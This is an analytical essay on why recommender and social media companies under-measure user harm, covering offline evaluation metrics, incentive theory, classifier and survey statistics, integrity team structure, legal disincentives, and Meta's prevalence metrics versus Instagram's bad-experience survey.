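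In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) make a broader objection to this reliance on old data. They argue that the tests check whether a model can find what users already found, when a recommender is meant to find them something better. Statistical corrections can adjust for which items the previous system showed, but not for good items it never showed.

Software libraries build these habits into their default settings. tail-unica's *Evaluation Settings*, the documentation for a library derived from the RecBole research toolkit, lists five default metrics: recall, precision, NDCG, whether the list contains any relevant item, and how high the first one appears. Users have to select other measures themselves, such as item coverage, the share of the catalogue that gets recommended. WarpRec, another library, checks models during training by NDCG for the first five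 items by default. An engineer who accepts the defaults will get no warning that a model has started to recommend more harmful content.

Recent reviews show that the datasets used to test recommenders have changed little. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) examined 517 papers published between 2001 and 2024 and counted 1,497 uses of datasets, of which 361 involved films, 62 social networks and 45 video, including short video. MovieLens-1M, a set of film ratings, is still a general benchmark for many kinds of recommender. Companies keep some of the more relevant data private, which limits what academics can test. *TADT-CSA*, which includes data from a short-video app, also tests its model on the old Netflix ratings and calls recall and NDCG "industry-standard".

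Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, reviewed 50 papers from a conference track devoted to checking and repeating earlier work. NDCG and recall were the most common metrics, diversity and fairness appeared only sporadically, and RMSE had largely fallen out of use. Researchers who repeated an experiment often added new models and metrics but usually kept the old datasets. Said and colleagues report that in an earlier set of papers about evaluation, 32% used a single metric and more than 70% used three or fewer.

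These reviews count academic papers, however, and companies don't launch a feed based on its score on a film ratings dataset. Jannach and Bauer point out that industry reports use business measures of success specific to each product, and that several studies, including one from Netflix, found that offline scores predict live performance poorly. The inherited metrics probably matter most in offline testing, when a team chooses which models to A/B test, and less in launch decisions, where the company uses its own metrics.

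### Rewarding what is easy to count

Jannach and Bauer blame the researchers' habits on the "McNamara fallacy", the mistake of basing decisions solely on quantitative measures, especially ones that are easy to take. It is named after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary said to have relied too heavily on such measures during the Vietnam War. Of 117 recommender papers at two major AI conferences in 2018 and 2019, more than 92% relied entirely on offline experiments, as did almost three in four papers at the field's own conference.

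They argue that more accurate predictions may not make a recommender better. A shop may correctly predict that a customer wants a certain kettle, but if she was going to buy it anyway, recommending it gains the shop nothing and takes up space that another product could have used. They want researchers to decide whom a system is meant to benefit and what risks it carries, then choose methods that can detect those effects, such as user studies and field tests.

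This is a criticism of priorities as well as tools. If researchers could have run user studies and mostly chose not to, difficulty explains only part of the gap. Some researchers have tried to change the habit. *EvalRS 2023* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop to promote tests of fairness and robustness, which followed a contest with more than 150 participants. Two years later, Said and colleagues judged that standard practice had changed little.

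Economists have a more precise account of how easy measures crowd out hard ones. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the exam and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, and the paper's model shows when they are right.

Suppose an engineer divides her time between increasing user sessions, which her employer can measure, and preventing harm, which it can't. She finds both tasks equally tiring and is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. Because she has no financial reason to prefer either task, she will follow an instruction to spend 20 hours on each. If the company then adds a bonus for sessions, she will earn more for every hour she moves from preventing harm to increasing sessions, so she will spend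 all 40 hours on sessions.

If the value of her work to the company is the hours she spends on one task multiplied by the hours on the other, it is worth 20 × 20 = 400 under the fixed salary. Under the bonus it is worth nothing, however many hours she works, because she spends none on harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential in this way, the best bonus for the measured task is zero, even if the worker doesn't mind an unpredictable income. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the case for rewarding another task that competes for the same time.

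Under this model, a team of decent people can neglect harm without anyone telling them to. But the model also weakens the excuse that harm is hard to measure, because a company that cannot measure harm has a reason to reduce its rewards for engagement and is making a choice if it keeps them strong. The result also depends on the neglect hurting the employer. If the harm falls on users or strangers and the company loses nothing by it, a large bonus for sessions may be the most profitable arrangement, and the explanation is again money rather than the difficulty of measurement.

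Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest another solution: giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to someone else. A separate integrity team seems to be an example. But this works only if the tasks are separate, and an engineer who changes a ranking formula to get more comments may increase bullying with the same change.

### What classifiers and surveys can fix

A language model can check each comment a user receives against a written definition of bullying and label it, for far less than a human reviewer would cost. This weakens the argument that harm is too expensive to count. How much it helps depends on the model's mistakes, and for a rare harm, false alarms matter much more than missed cases.

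A classifier might catch 90% of users who suffer a harm and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. If the harm affects one user in a thousand, then among a million users the classifier correctly flags 900 and wrongly flags 9,990. Only about 8% of the flags are right, and the apparent rate of harm is almost 11 times the true one. Analysts can correct the total only if they know the error rates very precisely. If they believe the false-alarm rate is 0.9% when it is really 1%, their corrected estimate will be about twice the true figure.

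In an A/B test, false alarms that are equally common in both groups cancel out on average, but they add noise. The sample-size rule shows how much this matters for detecting the same 5% rise:

| Share of real cases caught | Share of unharmed users wrongly flagged | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 6.4 million |
| 90% | 0.1% | 15 million |
| 90% | 1% | 87 million |
| 70% | 0.01% | 10.4 million |
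| 90%, then staff check every flag | 0% | 7.1 million |

A classifier that misses 30% of cases but raises fewer false alarms is more useful here than one that misses 10%. The last row assumes that staff make no mistakes, and it is the best argument for the new tools. Staff would have to check about 77,000 flagged users in each group, which is a lot of work but far less than reading the comments of 7.1 million users.

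The false-alarm rate may also differ between the groups. If a new ranking brings more sarcasm into people's feeds, a classifier may mistake some of it for abuse. A shift in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.01% would produce a difference more than twice as large as the real 5% rise in harm. An accuracy score from a general benchmark cannot rule this out, so a team needs people to label a sample from both versions of its own product in each language, since a classifier that works in one language may fail in another.

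Surveys can detect harm that leaves no trace in the text, and Instagram has used one to ask about bad experiences. They work best for common experiences. If one user in ten says that someone bullied them in the past week, a test needs 57,600 answers per group to detect a 5% change in that rate. If only one person in 20 replies, the company has to ask about 1.15 million people in each group. The survey won't reach people who left the app because of the bullying, so a change that drives victims away can make the results look better.

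Both tools lower the cost of collecting data, but a small company still has too few users to detect a modest rise in a rare harm, and neither tool alone lets a two-week test catch a harm that develops slowly. The largest platforms had enough users before the current language models existed, and at least one also had the tools. Facebook combined a survey with a classifier in its "bad for the world" experiments in 2020, got a usable measure of harm, and still chose the weaker fix.

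## The case that team structure and legal risk keep harm out

Former integrity staff, and researchers who have interviewed people in similar jobs, attribute outcomes like that of Facebook's "bad for the world" experiments to how companies divide up work. A product team is responsible for engagement metrics, earns promotions by raising them and decides what to launch. A separate team studies harm, and it has to persuade the product team to act and show that acting won't reduce engagement. Lawyers may give both teams a reason not to study harm, because a written finding can end up in court. On this view, harm can stay out of product evaluations even at a company with good tools and executives willing to lose a little engagement.

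### Who has to prove what

BNN Bloomberg reports, based on internal documents, that Facebook's integrity team consistently faced high barriers to launching anything new and had to explain any potential effect on growth and engagement. One such barrier was the condition in Anna Stepanov's 2020 memo that a fix for harmful reshares must not materially reduce "meaningful social interactions".

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes an even higher standard of proof at a large company that made its money from engagement. A former intern there said his team studied whether to make the company's AI products more responsible by adding friction, meaning features that slow users down. To succeed, the team had to prove that the company would lose more money without the friction than with it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

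The other half of the claim is that growth teams don't have to show that their changes are harmless. This is harder to document because there are no records of a missing requirement. The best evidence in the same study comes from a director at a large technology company. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms, but he said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He explained that small teams could not audit every product and that launches already had their own reviews and metrics.

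The burden of proof matters most when harm is rare, because a typical test can't show whether a change raised or lowered it. Suppose a harm affects one user in a thousand, and a company tests changes on a million users in each group. Each group will have about 1,000 cases, and analysts will treat a difference as real only if it exceeds about 88 cases. If a growth team's change raises the harm by 5%, or 50 cases, the test has an 80% chance of missing the increase, and the change launches. The test is just as likely to miss a 5% reduction from an integrity team's fix, which leaves the team without evidence that the fix worked. But if the fix also reduces the share of users who open the app each day by 0.5%, from 60% to 59.7%, the test will detect that loss 99% of the time.

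Reversing the burden of proof, as Spotify's stricter guardrail rule does, would block too many harmless changes. With a limit of 5%, a change with no effect on harm would fail about 80% of the time. A company that runs 10,000 experiments a year could not work that way. It could instead reserve the strict rule for changes that are likely to be risky, or measure harm across many changes together in a large holdout group.

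The unequal burden can also lead teams to undo fixes that have already launched. Sahar Massachi, a co-founder of the Integrity Institute, an organisation for integrity workers, argues that each success gives every other team an incentive to reverse it. Suppose an integrity team lowers the weight on comments in a feed's ranking and sessions fall by 0.3%. A year later, a growth team that has never heard of the fix tries a higher weight, sees sessions rise by 0.3% and launches the change. Massachi stresses that teams often do this unknowingly.

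Integrity staff at Facebook also had to satisfy people outside the product teams. The internal memo *Political Influence on Content Policy at Facebook* says that the communications and public policy teams gave input on integrity changes and often blocked those that could harm powerful political actors. Its author wanted a firewall between content policy and other parts of the company. These vetoes protected political relationships, so a fix could be blocked even if it didn't reduce engagement.

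Legal teams are the clearest example of teams outside product that can stop something. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Practices in Industry*, interviewed 11 machine-learning engineers and researchers who built recommender systems at seven large technology companies. All the companies had a fairness team, but most of the engineers said they could choose whether to act on its feedback. They could not ignore the legal team, which controlled what user data they could have. One of them said, "If they said no, then it is a clear No."

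The engineers didn't resent the legal team's authority. They found its rules clear and understood the reasons for them, and some wanted equally clear guidance on fairness. The lawyers also got involved before anyone built a model, while the fairness team usually arrived during live testing and sometimes commented on a version the engineers had already replaced. So companies can give a specialist team binding authority over engineers, and these companies had given it to the team that protected them from lawsuits.

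### Time, promotion and ownership

The engineers spoke to Yan and colleagues over three weeks in 2022. Nine said they spent roughly 5% of their working time, or about two hours a week, on finding and reducing bias, and the other two spent up to 10%. They took turns being on call for models that stopped working, but did not treat unfair recommendations as an emergency. Some of the engineers evidently agreed with their employers' priorities. Only two thought they should spend much more time on bias. One engineer said the harm from their former platform was "not so 'bad'" and that engineers had no incentive to spend half their time on it.

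Staff who evaluate harm also run short of time. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people between June and August 2024 who tested products built on large language models for representational harms. These harms occur when a system demeans a social group or fails to recognise that it exists. Four said they had limited incentives to measure them, especially compared with harms such as a product working less well for some users. Several gave low priority to any harm they didn't already know how to reduce. This saves time in the short run, but a company that measures only the harms it can already reduce will have no data to justify looking for ways to reduce the others.

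Promotion also depends on work other than reducing harm. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019, about their work on fairness and the social effects of AI. Eleven did this work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and some of these volunteers struggled to make it count in their performance reviews. Most interviewees had no metric that captured what they achieved, so they translated it into clicks, new users or revenue.

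Ali and colleagues heard much the same from the 25 people they interviewed, most of whom worked on AI ethics at technology companies. One trust and safety worker said that quarterly goals for revenue or monthly users would get in the way no matter how much people wanted to do a good job. Early in his career, someone had told him that everything would change if he got the chief executive to make ethics one of the company's main metrics.

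Facebook seems to have tried something similar. In questions to the company (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2021), a senator cited testimony by Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of social media. Harris had said that Facebook set teams' goals with metrics such as sessions and growth in weekly active users, and that it had abandoned a brief experiment with goals for social impact. The senator asked which metrics determined performance and pay. Facebook began its reply by saying that its goals and incentives were meant to build "the best app over the long term".

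Responsibility for addressing harm is often unclear. When one of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees raised unfairness or harm at work, the response was "Whose job is this?" New America's *Meta's Missteps* describes an extreme case from the exit memo of Sophie Zhang, a data scientist who left Facebook in 2020. Zhang wrote that she was the main employee responsible for finding and fighting government-backed influence operations, on top of her core duties. When she asked for more support, the company told her it couldn't spare the resources.

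Even a clear owner may not last, because companies often reorganise their teams. The intern who had to prove the case for friction had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects earlier staff had tried. A company can also close the team, as Twitter did with its algorithm-audit team in 2022.

All four studies drew on small groups of people who were willing to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Harvey and colleagues sent 73 unsolicited emails and got one interview, and people often declined because of confidentiality agreements. Those who did agree may have had more complaints than most. The studies also deal mainly with bias and fairness, so they offer little direct evidence on bullying or compulsive use. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had trouble with the tools as well as with their employers. All of them had rejected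 some publicly available test because it didn't measure the right thing or didn't suit the product.

A deeper objection is that team structure may not be a separate cause. Executives decide which teams have a veto and which metrics earn promotions, so a weak integrity team may reflect how much they value engagement. The Shorenstein Center's *Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative (DIGI)* takes this view in its case study of Instagram's hidden like counts, arguing that the most senior people enforced commercial priorities despite considerable internal support for integrity work.

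But team structure can also block changes that would reduce harm without making the product worse. The trust and safety worker told Ali and colleagues that product teams often feared ethics changes would make their models less accurate, but that he didn't find this in practice. If a team rejects a change because it expects a loss, and nobody has to test for that loss, the company can miss a chance to reduce harm with no downside. In such cases, changing who bears the burden of proof would help even if executives' priorities stayed the same.

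### The well-being team at Instagram

George Volichenko, a data scientist, worked on Instagram's teen mental well-being team from April 2022 to February 2023. On 24 August 2026 he testified about it under subpoena at a federal trial in Oakland, California, where four states accused Meta of designing its apps to addict children.

One of his first tasks was to find out how many teenagers used "Take a Break", which prompts users to stop for 10 minutes after a set time on the app. Teenagers had to turn it on themselves, and almost none did. The team's figure was 0.165% of teenage users, and a later review put it at 0.2%. Platformer describes the 0.165% as the share who enabled the prompt, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, describes it as an upper limit on the share who turned it on and then took the break. Either way, the feature could hardly have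 reduced teenagers' overall use.

The team wanted to turn the prompt on by default. According to MLex (2026), the fullest account of the testimony, the staff thought it unrealistic to ask for this for all teenagers, so they proposed it only for users joining Instagram at 13. Meta's leadership refused. Volichenko told the jury that "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable."

His explanation of the refusal supports both the structural account and the engagement account. He said managers feared large declines in Instagram's audience metrics, and several levels of leadership would have had to report any decline to their superiors and explain it. He described no similar duty to explain why 99.8% of teenagers weren't using a safety feature. He also mentioned no test that had measured a decline, though Instagram could have run one by turning the prompt on for a random group of new 13-year-olds.

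Volichenko testified that when he raised the low figures with his manager, the manager told him not to worry too much about them, "because the team existed partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits". Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*, gives the word as "primarily", but both MLex and the Daily Journal's *Ex-Meta scientist says wellbeing team partly aimed to shield company from lawsuits* (2026) quote "partially". The difference matters because a team that exists partly for legal protection may also exist to help teenagers.

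Volichenko was recalling the remark from a private conversation more than three years earlier. It is evidence of what his manager believed, but the manager may not have known why executives set up the team. Volichenko said that the guidance from leadership and the team's limited freedom to act convinced him the remark was true, and he left soon afterwards. On cross-examination, Meta's lawyer established that Volichenko had rarely stayed at any technology company for more than two years. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objected to the focus on a single feature when the company had launched many for safety and well-being. Meta settled with the states two days after Volichenko first testified, so the jury never decided how much weight Volichenko's account deserved.

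### The legal cost of knowing

In American lawsuits, each side can demand the other's internal documents before trial, a process called discovery. A company that never studied a harm can say it didn't know about it, but if it did study the harm, the other side can show the jury the report, its date and the names of the executives who received it. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026), a witness campaigning over children's deaths said that discovery had finally produced the truth in the companies' "own words, and their own records".

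Research has already caused legal trouble for Meta. Instagram head Adam Mosseri faced criticism at a Los Angeles trial in February 2026 for keeping features that researchers had flagged as harmful to teenagers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Boss Grilled at Trial Over Profit Versus Youth Safety* (2026). The research gave the plaintiff's lawyers one of their best lines of questioning.

A company can sometimes save money by not studying whether a feature causes harm. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a feature seriously harms teenagers, and that fixing the feature would cost $50 million. If the harm is real, lawsuits will cost $20 million if the company didn't know about it and $200 million if it knew and did nothing. If it runs a study and finds the harm, it will choose the $50 million fix, so its expected cost is 10% of $50 million, or $5 million. Without a study, its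 expected cost is 10% of $20 million, or $2 million. The company therefore expects to save $3 million by not running the study, even though it would have fixed the problem if it had known.

The decision would change if the penalty for not knowing rose above $50 million, but not if the penalty for knowing rose from $200 million to $2 billion, because the company would still pay for the fix if it found the harm. The example leaves out any benefit to the company from a safer product, which would favour the study.

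The evidence that Meta cut back research for this reason is weaker than the argument that it would. Platformer states that Meta "dramatically curtailed internal research and data sharing" after Frances Haugen's disclosures in 2021, but gives no figures or source. Volichenko testified that the company routinely marked sensitive messages as covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects requests for legal advice from discovery. He said the label went on "essentially anything that we wouldn't want the public to see". Meta's lawyers told the judge that the company had done nothing wrong.

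The states also questioned Mosseri about an alleged policy that let lawyers review internal presentations to remove information or shield him from problems. He denied knowing of such a policy, The Jerusalem Post reports, and said, "I am not trying to encourage my team to hide anything." He wanted any information Instagram released about children's safety to be high quality and backed by experts.

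Meta did not stop all its research after 2021, since Volichenko's team was measuring the failure of its own tools in 2022. Research can also help a company in court. Meta argued, as part of its defence, that its studies had found no clear link between teenagers' use of social media and poor well-being. Companies therefore have a reason to continue studies likely to be reassuring and drop the others, which would be harder for outsiders to notice than a complete halt.

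Users' ages on Instagram are the best-documented example of something a company has a legal reason not to know. A US law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, requires parents' consent before a company collects data on children under 13. For services not aimed at children, this duty applies only if the company actually knows that a user is under 13. *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, described Instagram's attitude to such users as "Don't ask, don't tell". The states alleged that Meta's researchers were careful to design studies that wouldn't reveal users under 13. Meta rejected the states' claims and said that its rules require users to be at least 13.

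### When not knowing is a liability

Avoiding evidence of under-13 users didn't protect Meta from being sued over them. According to Platformer, the states' evidence that Meta knew about these children included its researchers' discussions of how to avoid finding them. People who decide not to investigate something usually have to tell each other what to avoid, and those messages are also open to discovery in a lawsuit. Meta had other records that were hard to explain away, including charts of Instagram's popularity among 11- and 12-year-olds.

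A lack of data can also count against a company in court. In Tennessee's 2026 trial against Meta, a former Facebook safety executive testified that the company's definition of "problematic use" was deficient and lacked data, according to Law360's *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies*. If juries accept arguments like this, companies will face greater penalties for not knowing, and research will start to become the safer choice.

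Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity can also get harm work started. Rakova and colleagues found that most organisations acted on harms only under outside pressure, and that legal compliance was one thing that could prompt them to act. Some staff won support by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. If Volichenko's manager was right, the threat of lawsuits helped justify a well-being team at Instagram.

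Legal pressure of this kind rewards a company for having a safety feature, whether or not the feature works. MLex reports that in earlier trials Meta cited "Take a Break" as evidence that it had taken concrete steps to protect teenagers, and that its opponents answered with figures showing how few people used it. A company in that position has reason to build many safety tools but little reason to measure what they do, because the results could weaken its defence.

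Legal duties, too, sometimes bind companies less firmly than the recommender engineers' accounts suggest. If a company is willing to break a rule and pay the fine, the size of the fine matters as much as the rule. The Oakland jury saw a Meta document that included the line "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Instagram's director of product design, Francesco Fogu, testified that he did not remember whether he had written it.

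Meta's own well-being team asked the company to make the break prompt the default for 13-year-olds, and it refused. Meta then made the prompt the default for teenagers when it launched separate teen accounts in 2024, the year after the states sued. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the change.

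## The companies' case that they already measure harm, and the dispute over what to count

Meta and YouTube tell critics that they already measure harm and publish the results. For years both companies have sampled what people view, had reviewers check the sample against written rules, and reported the share of views that went to content breaking those rules. That share is usually a small fraction of 1%. But when Instagram surveyed its users in 2021, about half reported at least one bad experience on the app in the past week. Critics say the companies publicise the method that makes them look better, while Meta says it uses both methods.

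### Counting views that break the rules

Facebook calls its measure prevalence. Facebook (2019) explains that content does harm by being seen, so counting bad posts would be misleading. One post may reach a million people in an hour, while another stays online for years unread. The company therefore samples views, and reviewers label the views of posts that should not have been on the site. A post's chance of entering the sample is proportional to its number of views. Facebook compares this to testing air quality, where regulators measure the concentration of a pollutant.

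Prevalence is more informative than a count of removed posts, which rises both when a company gets better at finding bad posts and when users write more of them. It also covers posts that nobody flagged and posts that people saw before a reviewer reached them or after a reviewer wrongly cleared them.

Facebook first published prevalence figures in May 2018. In Maynard's independent dataset, *Meta — Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the series of reports goes back to the last quarter of 2017. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021), the company's head of integrity called prevalence "the most important measure". The prevalence of hate speech on Facebook was then about 0.05% of views, having fallen by almost half over the previous three quarters.

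Meta's latest figures, in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), cover the second quarter of 2026. Adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook, down from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025. Meta credits the drop to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook and from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% on Instagram, which Meta attributes to world events.

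YouTube's violative view rate works in much the same way and leaves out spam, as Google's *Transparency Report* explains. YouTube had measured the rate since 2017 (YouTube, 2021) but first published it on 6 April 2021, according to The Star's *YouTube says rule-breaking videos get scant views* (2021). In the last quarter of 2020, the rate was 0.16–0.18%, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000. In late 2017, it was 72 in every 10,000, according to Kastrenakes's *YouTube claims it's getting better at enforcing its own moderation rules*.

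Meta has also let outsiders review its metrics. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) describes an advisory group that received confidential details of the company's sampling and labelling and considered, among other things, whether the published metrics were the most informative ones. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes the accounting firm EY's examination of whether Meta had calculated its metrics accurately. Accountants can confirm that a company counted correctly under its own definitions, but not that those definitions cover what hurts people.

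Measuring such small rates takes a lot of labelling. With a purely random sample of n views, the margin of error is about

e = 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the prevalence. To measure a prevalence of 0.05% to within 0.005 percentage points either way, reviewers would have to label about 770,000 views. A large company can do that once a quarter. But to detect a 5% rise from 0.05% in an A/B test, the usual sample-size rule requires about 12.8 million labelled views in each group. With human reviewers alone, then, prevalence suits a quarterly report much better than a launch decision. Companies can reduce the work by sampling suspicious posts more heavily and correcting for it, or by having software label the views. In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company would start using AI tools to measure prevalence.

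### What Instagram asked its users

Arturo Béjar ran safety engineering at Facebook until 2015 and returned in 2019 to consult for Instagram's well-being team for two years. With his encouragement, Instagram developed a survey called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, or BEEF. An internal slide deck from Instagram (2024), which became public as an exhibit in New Mexico's suit against Meta, describes how the survey worked.

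Instagram surveyed a random sample of users between 27 June and 8 July 2021. It asked each person about five issues chosen at random from a list of 22. The list included bullying, unwanted sexual advances and threats of self-harm, but also app crashes, too many ads and too small an audience for one's posts. For each issue, people could answer "Yes, during the last 7 days", "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "No". Anyone who reported a recent experience then answered further questions about one issue, such as where on Instagram it had happened and what they had done about it.

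The survey went to users of the live product and to a holdout group that had not received the well-being teams' changes from the first half of 2021. The researchers wanted a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point between the groups.

To detect a one-point difference on an issue that affects 25% of users, the sample-size rule requires 16 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.01², or 30,000 answers per group. Because each person saw only 5 of the 22 questions, Instagram would need 30,000 × 22/5, or 132,000 people per group. If the nearly 240,000 participants were split evenly between two groups, the survey could detect a difference of about 1.05 points on such an issue, and smaller differences on rarer issues. Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*, which includes an interview with Béjar, gives a total of 270,000 participants, which would have been just enough to detect a one-point difference.

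Compared with the holdout group, users of the live product were significantly less likely to report disturbing images or trouble posting, and more likely to report worries about how Instagram used their data. The deck mentions no other significant differences. So the survey detected two improvements from the well-being teams' half a year of work, though it could have missed smaller ones. The comparison covered only those teams' changes. Growth teams' changes presumably reached both groups, so the survey could not show whether those changes had made anything worse.

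In the past week, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of the five issues. The share was 54.1% at ages 13 to 15, 57.3% at 16 and 17, and 31.2% at 45 and over. The researchers knew the ages of only 67.5% of respondents, because age was the last question and the rest stopped before reaching it.

The 51.6% is a poor measure of harm. It includes people whose only complaint was a crash or too many ads, so it overstates how many were harmed in any serious sense. But it also leaves out bad experiences that the survey didn't ask people about. If each issue affected 13.5% of users independently of the others, asking each person about five issues would give 51.6%, and asking about all 22 would give 96%. The same people tend to have several bad experiences, so the real figure for all 22 would be lower, but the result still depends heavily on how many questions each person gets.

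The results for single issues are more useful. On 5 October 2021, Béjar emailed Zuckerberg that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Researchers later revised this to 13%. Béjar explains in a guide to his *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (2023) that the error arose because the first table by age covered only people who had reported at least one bad experience. Multiplying its figures by 54.1%, the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who had reported one, gives a rough estimate for the whole age group.

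| Experience in the past week, ages 13 to 15 | First figure | Estimate for the whole age group |
|---|---|---|
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% | 13.2% |
| Was the target of bullying | 21.8% | 11.8% |
| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | 39.4% | 21.3% |

These estimates fit the other published results. The deck reports that 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls in this age group were targets of bullying, and the estimate falls between the two. Rozen (2026) reports for Reuters that 19% of the age group had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images, and about 8% had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to.

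### How both kinds of figure can be right

According to *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), 26% of surveyed Instagram users under 16 recalled a bad experience in the past week from seeing hostility towards someone's race, religion or identity. In the same year, Facebook estimated that hate speech made up 0.05% of views. The figures come from different apps, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

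Much of the gap can come from counting people instead of views. If every user sees 300 posts a day, or 2,100 a week, and 0.05% of views are of posts that break the rules, the result depends on how those views are distributed. If they are spread evenly, each user's chance of seeing at least one violation in a week is 1 − 0.9995²¹⁰⁰, or about 65%. If they all fall on 2% of users, each of those users sees about 50 violations a week and everyone else sees none.

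Users also count as harm some things that the rules allow. In his email to Zuckerberg, Béjar wrote that his 16-year-old daughter had posted about cars and received the comment "Get back to the kitchen". It upset her deeply but did not come close to breaking Instagram's rules. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a Senate subcommittee that by 2015, Facebook knew that well over 90% of the problems people reported broke no rule. In half of the cases that teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to outsiders. His documents also cite 2018 Facebook research in which users rated "borderline" posts, which come close to breaking the rules, as just as harmful as posts that broke them.

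Harm in private messages is also harder to measure. Among survey respondents who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% said it had happened in direct messages, and 93.8% said the sender was a stranger. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in a March 2025 deposition that most sexually explicit images also arrived in private messages. He said Meta had to consider users' privacy before reviewing these. Labeling public posts doesn't raise that problem, but a survey may be the only practical way to measure much of the harm in private messages.

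### Béjar's argument and Meta's reply

Béjar's main argument, which he made to the Senate subcommittee, is that once Meta adopts a metric, employees have concrete reasons to improve it, and the metric influences how many people work on the problem. For Meta, he said, "a problem that is not measured is a problem that doesn't exist." If prevalence is the only harm metric with goals attached, staff will work on removing posts that break the rules and neglect everything else that upsets people.

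He did not want Meta to stop measuring prevalence. His email praised the company for reducing it, but asked whether enforcing rules might address only a single-digit percentage of what was harming people. He estimated that 51% of Instagram users had a bad or harmful experience each week, that 1% of those reported it, and that 2% of those reports led Instagram to take the content down. Out of a million users, 510,000 would have a bad experience, 5,100 would report it and about 100 would get the content removed.

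These figures exaggerate the failure of the reporting system because they include problems such as app crashes, which involve no content for Instagram to take down. But other evidence suggests that reports undercount harm. Béjar's documents include earlier work by Facebook and Yale researchers, who held focus groups with 13- to 15-year-olds. The teenagers associated the word "report" with authority and getting into trouble, so the team changed the wording to "This post is a problem".

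In November 2020, Béjar and members of the well-being team proposed that Instagram set formal goals for reducing bad experiences, as users defined them. Instagram gave them more resources, which led to the survey, but did not adopt all their recommendations for regular measurement and goals. In 2023, Béjar asked regulators to make companies publish such measurements. He suggested that companies report the share of teenagers who had received unwanted sexual advances each quarter, perhaps on their earnings calls.

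A company might object that acting on harm its rules allow would mean censoring ordinary speech. Béjar accepted that stricter rules carried this risk and preferred to tell people privately when they had upset someone. Instagram tried this in an experiment prompted by the survey. When it told users that their post or comment had upset people, the users often deleted it themselves.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone called it absurd to suggest that user surveys conflicted with prevalence metrics, and said the company acted on both. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), Meta said surveys like these had led it to create warnings on comments and anonymous notifications about potentially hurtful content.

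Béjar's own documents partly support Meta here. They include an internal guide to an older survey, the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey, which asked Facebook and Instagram users about problems such as bullying, nudity and false information. The guide encouraged product teams to use the survey to check whether users noticed less harm after a fix, and included a page on setting goals based on the results. But it also said the team still hoped to develop a framework over the next two years for testing how experiments affected users' perceptions. Meta was running surveys, but they were not yet a standard part of its product tests.

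Stone also did not say in the reply whether a rise in either measure can stop a launch. Meta regularly published prevalence, but Mosseri said in his deposition that the company does not share survey results "in general". Béjar told the Senate subcommittee that the published data "grossly understated" how often users experienced harm. In August 2026 he testified in the states' trial against Meta, in which the states alleged that the company had lied to the public about its platforms' risks, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026).

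### The weaknesses of surveys

Mosseri called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic", and this one has some of these problems. People misremember when things happened. The guide to Meta's older survey explains that if researchers ask only about the past seven days, some people include older experiences. Both surveys offered "more than 7 days ago" as an answer to reduce this error, but that can't remove it entirely.

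The survey's wording was also broad. Stone pointed out that it didn't define unwanted advances precisely, so a 14-year-old could have counted a clumsy compliment from a classmate as well as an explicit demand from an adult. The bullying question covered both threats and being left out. Someone may also feel worse about themselves after seeing a friend's holiday photos, which no company could reasonably prevent.

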